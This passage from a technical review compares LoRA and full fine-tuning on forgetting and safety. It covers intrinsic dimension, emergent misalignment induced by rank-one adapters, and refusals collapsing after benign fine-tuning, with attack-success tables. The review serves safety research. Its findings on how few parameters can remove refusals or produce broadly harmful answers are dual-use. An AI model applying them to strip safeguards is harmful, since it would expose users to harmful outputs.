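Aghajanyan and colleagues then pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ on six datasets every 10,000 updates. It fell throughout pretraining, although the model never saw those datasets. Larger pretrained models also tended to need fewer numbers, whereas size had barely mattered in the networks Li and colleagues trained from scratch. However, the pretrained models also differed in how their developers had pretrained them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret $d_{90}$ as the length of a task's description given what the model already contains, which would mean that better pretraining shortens the description.

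The 90% threshold is lenient. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the target is 76.5%, and always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question already scores at least 50%. Reaching the full 85% may take many more parameters. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the measured value depends on the chosen tolerance and the optimizer, so it isn't the true intrinsic dimension. In its experiments, networks with most of their weights removed often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than training in a random subspace needed, so fewer directions can evidently be enough when they are well chosen.

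### From few parameters to low rank

These results inspired Hu and colleagues to develop LoRA. They hypothesized that the update to each weight matrix also has a low "intrinsic rank". This does not follow from the measurements, because an update with very few trained numbers can still have full rank. With $d = 1$, the random-subspace method trains a single number, which scales a fixed random matrix added to each weight matrix, and a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix almost surely has rank 4,096. A rank-one LoRA update to a matrix of the same size requires 8,192 trained numbers.

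Hu and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis separately, on GPT-3. When they adapted two kinds of attention matrix, accuracy on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. When they adapted only one kind, accuracy was 68.8% at rank 1 and 70.5% at rank 4, so the rank a task needs depends partly on how many matrices are adapted. They did not expect a small rank to suffice for every task, and gave the example of a task in a different language from the one used for pretraining.

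Hu and colleagues also compared one rank-4 update with the matrix it changed. The update had a Frobenius norm of 6.91. The original matrix had a norm of 61.95, but its component along the update's directions had a norm of only 0.32, compared with 0.02 along random directions. They concluded that LoRA had amplified, by a factor of about 21.5, features that were already in the model but that pretraining had not emphasized. This would explain why a few directions can be enough to change behavior. It also suggests that a small update could bring out an unwanted behavior if the model already contains most of what the behavior requires.

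### Which solution training finds

A low intrinsic dimension means that many solutions exist, so we can't infer from it which one full fine-tuning will find. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had yet to show that ordinary gradient descent works within such a small space.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared a full fine-tuning update with noise, taken as the difference between two random initializations of the model. Counted as the number of singular values above 1% of the largest, the update's rank was 97% of the maximum, compared with 99.6% for noise. However, the update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its strongest direction held 4.2% of the energy, 6.6 times as much as in noise. Full fine-tuning clearly favored some directions, but the update was far from rank one.

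A small solution can still disrupt earlier behavior. In the toy problem, suppose all the weights start at zero and an old behavior depends on the first fifty adding up to zero. To make the first hundred add up to 1, gradient descent on the squared error raises each of them by 0.01. The first fifty then add up to 0.5, and the old behavior is lost. Raising only the other fifty, by 0.02 each, would have solved the new task equally well and preserved the old behavior, but the update to these hundred weights would have had a norm of 0.14 instead of 0.10, so gradient descent does not find it. Training in a random 10-dimensional subspace would not help, because the subspace contains only one solution, and its effect on the first fifty weights is random. To preserve the old behavior reliably, training needs some information about it.

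### Broad misalignment from rank-one adapters

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced this effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with rank-one LoRA adapters in only nine layers. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* found it in a 32-billion-parameter coding model after training adapters of rank 4 and rank 32 in a single layer.

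A separate team reproduced the effect with an even smaller update, a single rank-one adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and the share of coherent but harmful answers rose sharply. They saw no strong change on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The model's ordinary good conduct and its refusal of harmful requests are therefore separate behaviors, and this update mainly damaged the first.

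In the same experiments, the model's rapid recovery depended largely on a difference in answer length. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to restore the model, which then resisted another round of training on risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the restored model again.

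One rank-one solution need not resemble another. A post also titled *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a direction in one misaligned model's activations that researchers could use to reduce misalignment in other fine-tuned versions, including versions trained on other datasets or with higher-rank adapters. A minimal rank-one adapter learned a direction whose cosine similarity to that activation direction was only 0.04. Two random directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activations would typically have a similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude, so the match was above chance but very weak. The adapter's direction and the activation direction still had similar effects later in the network. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* compared whole weight updates and found more agreement. Updates from different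 harmful tasks had high cosine similarities and shared low-dimensional subspaces.

A model can also learn the bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found such a narrow solution by adding a KL divergence loss, which penalizes moving the model's output probabilities away from a reference. Without the penalty, training arrived at the general solution, which had a lower loss and was more stable. As in the toy problem, a solution that preserves the old behavior exists, but training on the new data alone does not find it.

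Restricting activations may be a better way to rule out the general solution than restricting the weight update. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that broad misalignment did not form when a small subspace was removed from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate of misaligned answers at 27.5%. Applying the original projection to the weight gradients instead had no effect. One possible reason is that updates outside the subspace can still alter activations that later layers turn into changes inside it. The behavior may need only a few directions in the activations, while many different weight updates can produce it.

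### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took the number of trained parameters far below what LoRA allows. Their method, TinyLoRA, writes each tuned matrix as

$$W' = W_0 + U_r\Sigma_r\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_iP_i\Big)V_r^\top.$$

Here $\Sigma_r$ holds the $r$ largest singular values of $W_0$, $U_r$ and $V_r$ hold the corresponding singular directions, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random $r$ by $r$ matrix. Training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. The main experiments used $r = 2$, so the update to each matrix has rank at most 2, but several matrices can share the same $v_i$, so a few numbers can alter matrices throughout the model.

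Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training needs more capacity because the model has to fit every detail of the written solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward for correct ones, and this reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt.

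It is less certain how much the model learned. In a second setup, which used harder training problems, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. Part of the larger gain in the first setup may therefore have come from the prompt or the answer format. But the average over six math benchmarks in the second setup rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, so the effect was not confined to easy problems. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2%. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether such small updates preserve other behaviors.

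### A subspace for refusals

Researchers have also used low-rank updates to teach models to refuse. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, started from models without safety training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features that are easier to interpret, to find the features that differed most between safe and unsafe responses. They then used the directions of these features to construct a subspace for initializing LoRA's matrix $B$.

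The method trained about 0.2% of the parameters. On Gemma-2-9B, a language model rated 99.6% of responses to harmful test requests as safe, compared with 92.4% for ordinary LoRA, 92.2% for full fine-tuning and 86.0% for DoRA. Full fine-tuning used one learning rate and the low-rank methods used another, so the comparison was not matched. The figures may also overstate how well the model learned to refuse. The sample responses that Wang and colleagues present as successes include rambling answers on unrelated topics, such as one that asks about the user's favorite superhero.

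The best result needed more than one direction. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of safe responses rose from 86.2% at rank 1 to 96.8% at rank 16, then fell to 92.4% at rank 32. During training, the chosen subspace turned by an average of 41 to 54 degrees, depending on the model, and a penalty that held it closer to its starting position made Gemma-2-2B slightly less safe. The experiment shows that a low-rank update can produce refusals, but not that refusals are located in the particular subspace the researchers identified. Several groups have shown that low-rank training can also remove refusals.

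### Low dimension and fragility

When changing a behavior requires only a few directions, someone can change it on purpose by training few parameters. LoRA's rank limit then doesn't prevent the change, much as a rank-one update can exactly cancel a rank-one edit. If the trends with model size extend to alignment, larger models may lose their alignment with even fewer trained parameters, but Aghajanyan and colleagues and Morris and colleagues measured only how models learn new tasks.

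A random update barely overlaps with any given direction. In 4,096 dimensions, it would typically have to be about 64 times as large as a targeted update to move the model equally far along that direction. In this respect, a behavior that depends on few directions is harder to damage by accident. In the toy problem, a task can fail in as many ways as it has conditions, so a task with fewer conditions has fewer ways to fail.

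But fine-tuning does not move the weights at random. Training on the financial-advice data damaged the model's conduct on other topics without anyone aiming the data at them. Recognizing paraphrases and solving math problems also took few trained parameters, so low dimension alone can't explain why a model would lose its refusals before its other abilities. Whether refusals go first depends on how strongly the new data push the weights in the directions that matter for refusing.

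## Comparisons of methods on general ability

Researchers measure how much a fine-tuning method affects unrelated skills by training copies of one model on the same data with different methods, then testing skills the data did not cover. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B separately on code and on mathematics, by either continued pretraining or instruction tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python files or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used up to 16 passes over 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, or 103 million tokens of math problems with solutions.

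"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. LoRA adapted all the main matrices in every layer, with $\alpha = 2r$, so the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ was 2 at every rank. The paper measured new learning by the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, or on GSM8K. It measured retention by the average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge.

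After training on 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning had a retention score of 0.545. LoRA scored 0.617 at rank 256, 0.626 at rank 64 and 0.635 at rank 16. After training on mathematical web pages, the methods were nearly equal. LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.616 after 20 billion tokens, while full fine-tuning scored 0.613 after 16 billion and 0.618 after 20 billion. Biderman and colleagues point out that those pages are largely English sentences, which may have kept the old abilities in use.

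### The objection that LoRA learned less

The models that kept the most had also learned the least. After the 20 billion tokens of code, HumanEval scores were 0.162, 0.196 and 0.224 for LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and 0.263 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's better retention could therefore simply reflect weaker learning. Biderman and colleagues recognize this and plot learning against forgetting. Their published scores also allow a rough matched comparison, using checkpoints that did about equally well on the new task:

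| Training data | Method | Amount of training | New task | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python files | LoRA, rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| Python files | Full fine-tuning | 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Math web pages | LoRA, rank 256 | 16 billion tokens | 0.203 | 0.620 |
| Math web pages | Full fine-tuning | 4 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.629 |
| Code instructions | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 passes | 0.498 | 0.631 |
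| Code instructions | Full fine-tuning | 8 passes | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Math instructions | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 passes | 0.625 | 0.599 |
| Math instructions | Full fine-tuning | 2 passes | 0.641 | 0.599 |

On the Python files, matching the methods on how much they learned shrinks LoRA's retention advantage from 0.072 to 0.018, so most of that advantage comes from LoRA learning less. In mathematics, the same matching leaves full fine-tuning retaining slightly more. On the code instructions, however, LoRA learned just as much as full fine-tuning and retained far more. Longer training doesn't explain that gap either, since full fine-tuning's retention had already fallen to 0.512 after four passes, with a lower HumanEval score than LoRA. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, did not bring full fine-tuning up to LoRA's retention on this dataset.

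The learning rate could explain part of the difference. On the Python files, both methods used a rate of $10^{-5}$, but LoRA usually needs a much higher one, so it probably trained more gently. For the code instructions, the best rate found for full fine-tuning was $5 \times 10^{-5}$, five times the best rate for the math instructions. Two other rates reached at least 90% of the best HumanEval score, and a lower rate might have preserved more general ability.

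Liu and colleagues dispute the 2024 result. When they compared the methods across every learning rate in their sweep, LoRA's advantage disappeared, because full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate. However, their sweep on Llama-2-7B used only the math instructions, where the earlier results already favored full fine-tuning. They tested the code instructions only on GPT-2-small, a far smaller model, so LoRA's largest advantage at 7 billion parameters has not been tested the same way. On GPT-2-small, higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low rank itself protects against forgetting.

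The ranking can also change with the length of training. On Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of conversations, math and code, full fine-tuning had the best retention after two passes, scoring 0.660 against 0.649 to 0.653 for LoRA. After six passes it had the worst, scoring 0.621 against 0.629 to 0.657 for LoRA.

### When LoRA learns as much

LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning in some settings. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, sweeping the learning rate for each condition. On two datasets of instructions and reasoning, high-rank LoRA lowered the loss at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept up at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. Thinking Machines attributes this to the adapter running out of capacity. In reinforcement learning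 on math problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. At one bit per attempt, a run of about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits of information, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters.

How well LoRA learns depends on which layers it adapts. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's weights, mattered most. Adapting only the attention matrices at rank 256 gave worse results than adapting only the feed-forward layers at rank 128, although both used about 250 million trainable parameters. Adapting both kinds was no better than adapting the feed-forward layers alone. Some early studies in which LoRA learned less may therefore have applied it to the wrong layers.

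The sweeps confirmed that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning. A fit over 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8, and very short runs seemed to favor about 15. Thinking Machines has no satisfactory explanation for the tenfold ratio. A simple derivation predicts a ratio equal to the model's hidden size divided by $2\alpha$, or 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 and $\alpha = 32$. LoRA's best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Under plain gradient descent, LoRA's first step shrinks as the rank grows, but Adam rescales the gradients, so the rank doesn't affect the step size at the start of training.

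The experiments showed that LoRA and full fine-tuning can often learn equally well, as measured by loss on the new kind of data and reward on the new task. They did not test old abilities, so they cannot show whether the two methods also forget equally when they learn equally.

### DoRA under tuned learning rates

Untuned learning rates also affect claims about LoRA's variants. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of the 64 papers they reviewed on these variants used a fixed learning rate. They tuned the rate for LoRA and nine variants, including DoRA, on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The methods' best scores on the new tasks were within 1 to 2% of one another. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also swept learning rates, on the language-understanding benchmark GLUE, and found only one variant that clearly beat LoRA's best score.

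Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of math or code, using six methods, five learning rates and three random seeds. For each method they chose the learning rate that did best on the new task, then measured forgetting as the rise in loss on 200 Wikipedia articles. They also fine-tuned an image generator. LoRA forgot least in 9 of the 12 settings. DoRA did not forget least in any setting but had the second-best average rank.

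DoRA may forget slightly more than LoRA because it learns slightly more: its mean score on the new task was higher in 10 of 14 comparisons. The difference in forgetting was small. After fine-tuning on code, Llama's loss on the Wikipedia articles rose by 0.0107 with LoRA and 0.0135 with DoRA. Qwen's rose by 0.0016 with LoRA and 0.0019 with DoRA, a smaller gap than the typical variation between seeds.

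The chosen learning rate could affect forgetting far more than the choice between LoRA and DoRA. For LoRA on Qwen, tuning on math selected a rate of $10^{-3}$ at rank 7 and $10^{-5}$ at rank 14. Test accuracy was 83.1% and 83.2%, but loss rose by 0.0237 at rank 7 and only 0.0020 at rank 14. When rates a hundredfold apart give nearly the same accuracy, small fluctuations can decide which one a researcher picks, and here forgetting differed about twelvefold. For Llama on math, tuning selected the same rate for LoRA and DoRA at every rank. DoRA's loss rose 5 to 10% more than LoRA's, a difference again about as large as the variation between seeds.

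Results for orthogonal fine-tuning also depend on learning-rate tuning. With rates tuned for each method, Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for orthogonal methods. *PEFT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark covering mathematics and medicine, reports that orthogonal fine-tuning often gives a strong trade-off between learning and retention, but Li and colleagues point out that the benchmark used a shared learning rate and one run per configuration.

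*Least but not Last* (2026) compares full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA on image classification. LoRA and DoRA gave almost the same results throughout, and both usually caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. On the DTD dataset, forgetting was 9.9 points for full fine-tuning, 19.7 for LoRA and 19.9 for DoRA, and LoRA and DoRA also learned slightly less. On CIFAR-10 the three were close, at 4.0, 4.3 and 4.2 points respectively.

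*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found a similar result in a language model, Qwen2.5, trained on material from official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks by an average of 1.9 points with a smaller training set and 4.7 points with a larger one. LoRA learned less and forgot more with both sets, and the gap was largest on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. These results show that LoRA doesn't always forget less than full fine-tuning, though it did forget less when Biderman and colleagues trained on code instructions and, at equal accuracy, in Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments.

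### How far the model's answers have moved

If neither the method nor the rank reliably predicts forgetting, a measurement of the model's outputs might. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for such a predictor by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran each training method under dozens of settings. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better.

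Their best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured only on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the fine-tuned model's. The divergence is zero if the two models agree, and grows when the fine-tuned model makes formerly likely answers unlikely. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks.

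Shenfeld and colleagues tested the predictor most thoroughly on a small three-layer network. It first learned to recognize pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, and then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the task had many solutions. They fitted a curve to forgetting for each candidate predictor and reported $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

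| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in activations (Euclidean distance) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Weight change therefore predicted forgetting to some extent, but much less well than the change in outputs did, with some large updates causing no forgetting and some small ones causing it. Rank could not predict forgetting because every training method produced full-rank updates, so this result provides little evidence about LoRA or effective rank. The comparison in the table also comes only from the small network. In the language models, KL divergence reached an $R^2$ of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute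 the unexplained variation partly to noisy measurements.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of answers the model already gives. Suppose the original model, shown a 4, gives probability 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to odd digits. Rewarding correct answers can remove the odd digits and scale up the rest, to 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". Supervised fine-tuning might instead train the model to answer "8" every time. Both solutions are perfect on the task, but the divergence from the fine-tuned to the original model is 0.22 for the first and 1.61 for the second. They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution with the smallest divergence in this direction. The theorem concerns the second predictor in the table, while the strongest results were for the first.

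Two further experiments support the explanation. Reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting when it used only correct answers as when it also penalized wrong ones, so learning from mistakes was not the source of its advantage. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the labels that minimized divergence for supervised training on the digits, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

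### What the comparisons can show about cause

Comparing the methods at their best learning rates shows developers what to expect in ordinary use, but a difference in retention can't then be attributed to rank, because the learning rate and the path of training also differ. A sweep over all learning rates shows what each method can achieve. If full fine-tuning can match LoRA's retention at a lower learning rate, that retention doesn't require a low-rank update, although LoRA may still forget less at the settings people normally choose.

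A higher learning rate can also mean that training has progressed further after the same number of steps. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small models on data that no longer used some of the rules they had learned. The models stopped using those rules sooner at higher learning rates, but the curves for three rates coincided when plotted against steps multiplied by learning rate. In that setting, comparing rates after equal numbers of steps would mostly compare early training with late training. Training progress can't fully explain the effect of learning rate in larger models, because Rofin and colleagues found more forgetting at higher rates even when the training loss was the same.

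The experiment with specially chosen labels is better evidence of cause than the correlations, because it changed the data while keeping the training method fixed. But different labels also produce different weight updates, so the experiment does not prove that divergence itself causes forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task should disrupt old knowledge. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) provides a possible mechanism in a simple linear classifier, where fitting arbitrary preferences among equally correct answers can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks, even when every label is correct.

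Their experiments varied the training data and how the model was rewarded, but did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. A direct test would measure divergence and forgetting across many runs of both methods. If all the runs fell on one curve, the parameterization would affect forgetting mainly by changing how far the outputs move. If LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot different amounts at the same divergence, the form of the update would also matter.

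## Refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data

LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning in preserving general ability often shrank when researchers compared runs that had learned equally well. The published gaps in refusals are much larger, but researchers have done less to match the runs behind them. Refusals weaken even in benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful content. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that one pass of full fine-tuning over Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of highly harmful responses from 0.3% to 16.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

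### A hundred examples

Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used three versions of each model: the released one, one with extra training on 256 safety examples, and one with extra training on about 10,000. The larger set paired harmful prompts from a public dataset with refusals written by GPT-4o. Both versions with extra training refused every request in HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned all six models with each method on 100 to 5,000 Alpaca examples, using rank 32 and $\alpha = 64$ for LoRA, and had a language model judge the responses. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over two random seeds.

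| Model and extra safety examples | Before | Full, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 | 0.0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

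After 100 examples, full fine-tuning had removed most refusals in every version, while the released models tuned with LoRA refused slightly more than before. With 5,000 examples, LoRA preserved fewer refusals, and the drop was much larger on Llama than on Qwen. A perfect score before fine-tuning also didn't reliably predict whether refusals would survive. The Llama version trained with 256 extra safety examples complied with 0% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, but after every run it complied more often than the released model did.

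Refusals also collapsed when full fine-tuning used 100 examples from Dolly, another instruction dataset, instead of Alpaca, with attack success rates between 64.5% and 79.6%. The collapse also occurred with a different method of safety training. Guo and colleagues safety-trained one Llama model with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and its attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.0% after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

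They also tested whether the damage comes from a few examples whose gradients resemble those of openly harmful training data. Choosing data by gradient can reduce the damage but not prevent it. Training the released Llama model on the 100 examples with the least resemblance still gave a rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A second way of ranking the examples gave 66.7%. For the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, the selection this second ranking rated safest did worse than a random one.

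### An uneven comparison

Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 20 examples for full fine-tuning, but $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and batches of 32 for LoRA. Five passes over 100 examples therefore took 25 steps with full fine-tuning and at most 20 with LoRA. The difference in learning rates matters more. LoRA's rate was four times that of full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in very short runs. By the tenfold rule, LoRA at $2 \times 10^{-4}$ corresponds to full fine-tuning at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so full fine-tuning ran at 2.5 times the comparable rate. Guo and colleagues also did not measure how well each model had learned to answer Alpaca's instructions, and LoRA may have learned little in 20 steps.

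Full fine-tuning also reduced the released Llama model's general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, the scores after the same numbers of examples were 68.2% and 65.3%. A run this damaging doesn't fairly represent full fine-tuning, and few developers would keep the resulting model.

That objection is weaker for Qwen. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the released model's MMLU score by only 4.6 points, yet attack success reached 63.6%. In the Qwen version with 256 extra safety examples, full fine-tuning on 100 examples gave an MMLU score of 70.9% and an attack success rate of 72.4%. LoRA on 5,000 examples gave a similar MMLU score, 71.6%, but an attack success rate of only 21.2%. Since general damage was roughly equal in these two cases, it can't explain the whole gap in attack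 success.

The match has its own weakness because it compares a very short run with a long one. In five of the six models, full fine-tuning gave a lower attack success rate after 5,000 examples than after 100, so the short run may have stopped when the rate was near its highest.

In the 2023 report, raising the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the rate Guo and colleagues used, roughly doubled the share of highly harmful responses at each batch size. After full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, that share was between 15.8% and 23.6% at the lower rate, depending on the batch size, and between 31.5% and 46.4% at the higher one. If the same factor applied to the released Llama-3.1 model, the lower rate would reduce its 75.4% to about 38%, still far above LoRA's 2.4%. This estimate is crude because the older experiment used another model and far more data.

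### Full fine-tuning with better settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimizer settings cause much of the loss of safety that others had blamed on fine-tuning itself. When they fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with settings from earlier work, 15.96% of AdvBench's harmful requests succeeded. They then varied the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient accumulation steps, and gave gentler runs more passes through the data so that those runs would not simply learn less. The best combination reduced attack success to 4.62% and raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

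The same paper includes a LoRA run on the same model:

| Method | AdvBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | Score on harmless prompts | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, usual settings | 15.96 | 57.50 | 80.48 | 32.58 |
| Full fine-tuning, tuned settings | 4.62 | 48.85 | 74.76 | 37.22 |
| LoRA | 3.72 | 44.40 | 73.33 | 42.78 |

On AdvBench, better settings closed about 93% of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA, leaving a difference of roughly five of the 520 requests. On WildJailbreak, where the requests use tricks to get past refusals, better settings closed about two thirds of the gap. The fully fine-tuned model with better settings and the LoRA model also lost similar amounts on harmless prompts, so they are a better-matched pair than the ones in the table from Guo and colleagues. However, Kim and colleagues give no rank or learning rate for LoRA,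 and they searched for better settings only for full fine-tuning. They did not run LoRA on the other models, where better settings helped a great deal but left more harm. Attack success fell from 63.46% to 13.27% on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 49.04% to 18.27% on a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model.

They attribute the effect to the size of the weight update, and report that models whose weights had moved further complied with more harmful requests. That correlation could have other causes, since a higher learning rate changes more than the distance travelled. A more direct test averaged the tuned weights with the original ones. Equal averaging replaces $W_0 + \Delta W$ with

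$$\tfrac{1}{2}W_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(W_0 + \Delta W) = W_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta W,$$

which halves the update without changing its rank or any of its directions. Attack success fell, and performance on ordinary tasks stayed fairly steady. For this model, then, size mattered with everything else about the update held fixed.

Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the original weights. By a standard deviation of 0.004, the refusals had disappeared, while general performance had declined only slowly. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, noise of that strength is an update with a Frobenius norm of about 16, spread over every direction. A large enough random update can evidently destroy refusals even though it barely overlaps with any particular direction.

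They count LoRA among the methods that keep updates small, saying that it explicitly constrains the norm of the update. But LoRA's formula constrains only the rank. $B$ and $A$ can grow without limit, so even a rank-one update can be large. If LoRA's updates were smaller in these experiments, that was because of the training settings rather than the formula.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), however, compared several methods that train few parameters and found only small differences in safety between learning rates or numbers of passes over the data. The choice of method mattered more. LoRA often improved safety, while methods that train an artificial prompt tended to reduce it. The paper did not test full fine-tuning, where a high learning rate seems to do the most harm. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) notes that too high a rate tended to cause catastrophic forgetting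 in full fine-tuning, while too low a rate made LoRA slow to converge. Its safety training used a rate of $10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning and $10^{-5}$ for LoRA, again a tenfold ratio.

### LoRA's share of the advantage

Cao and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning when training on benign data ($2 \times 10^{-4}$ versus $2 \times 10^{-5}$). They used LoRA at rank 16 and trained both methods for 200 steps with a batch size of eight. Full fine-tuning still weakened refusals more. Across three instruction datasets and three seeds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 53.5% to 84.4% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 34.0% to 59.0% after LoRA. Qwen3-8B complied with 40.6% to 70.8% after full fine-tuning and 23.3% to 33.7% after LoRA.

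These gaps are much narrower than the 73 points that separated the methods after 100 examples on the released Llama model. The LoRA figure is also far higher than the 2.4% in that shorter run, although LoRA had the same learning rate in both studies. This suggests that the 2.4% was so low in good part because the run was short. Results also varied with the seed. Among Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, three runs that differed only in the seed were typically 5 points apart, and in one case 26.

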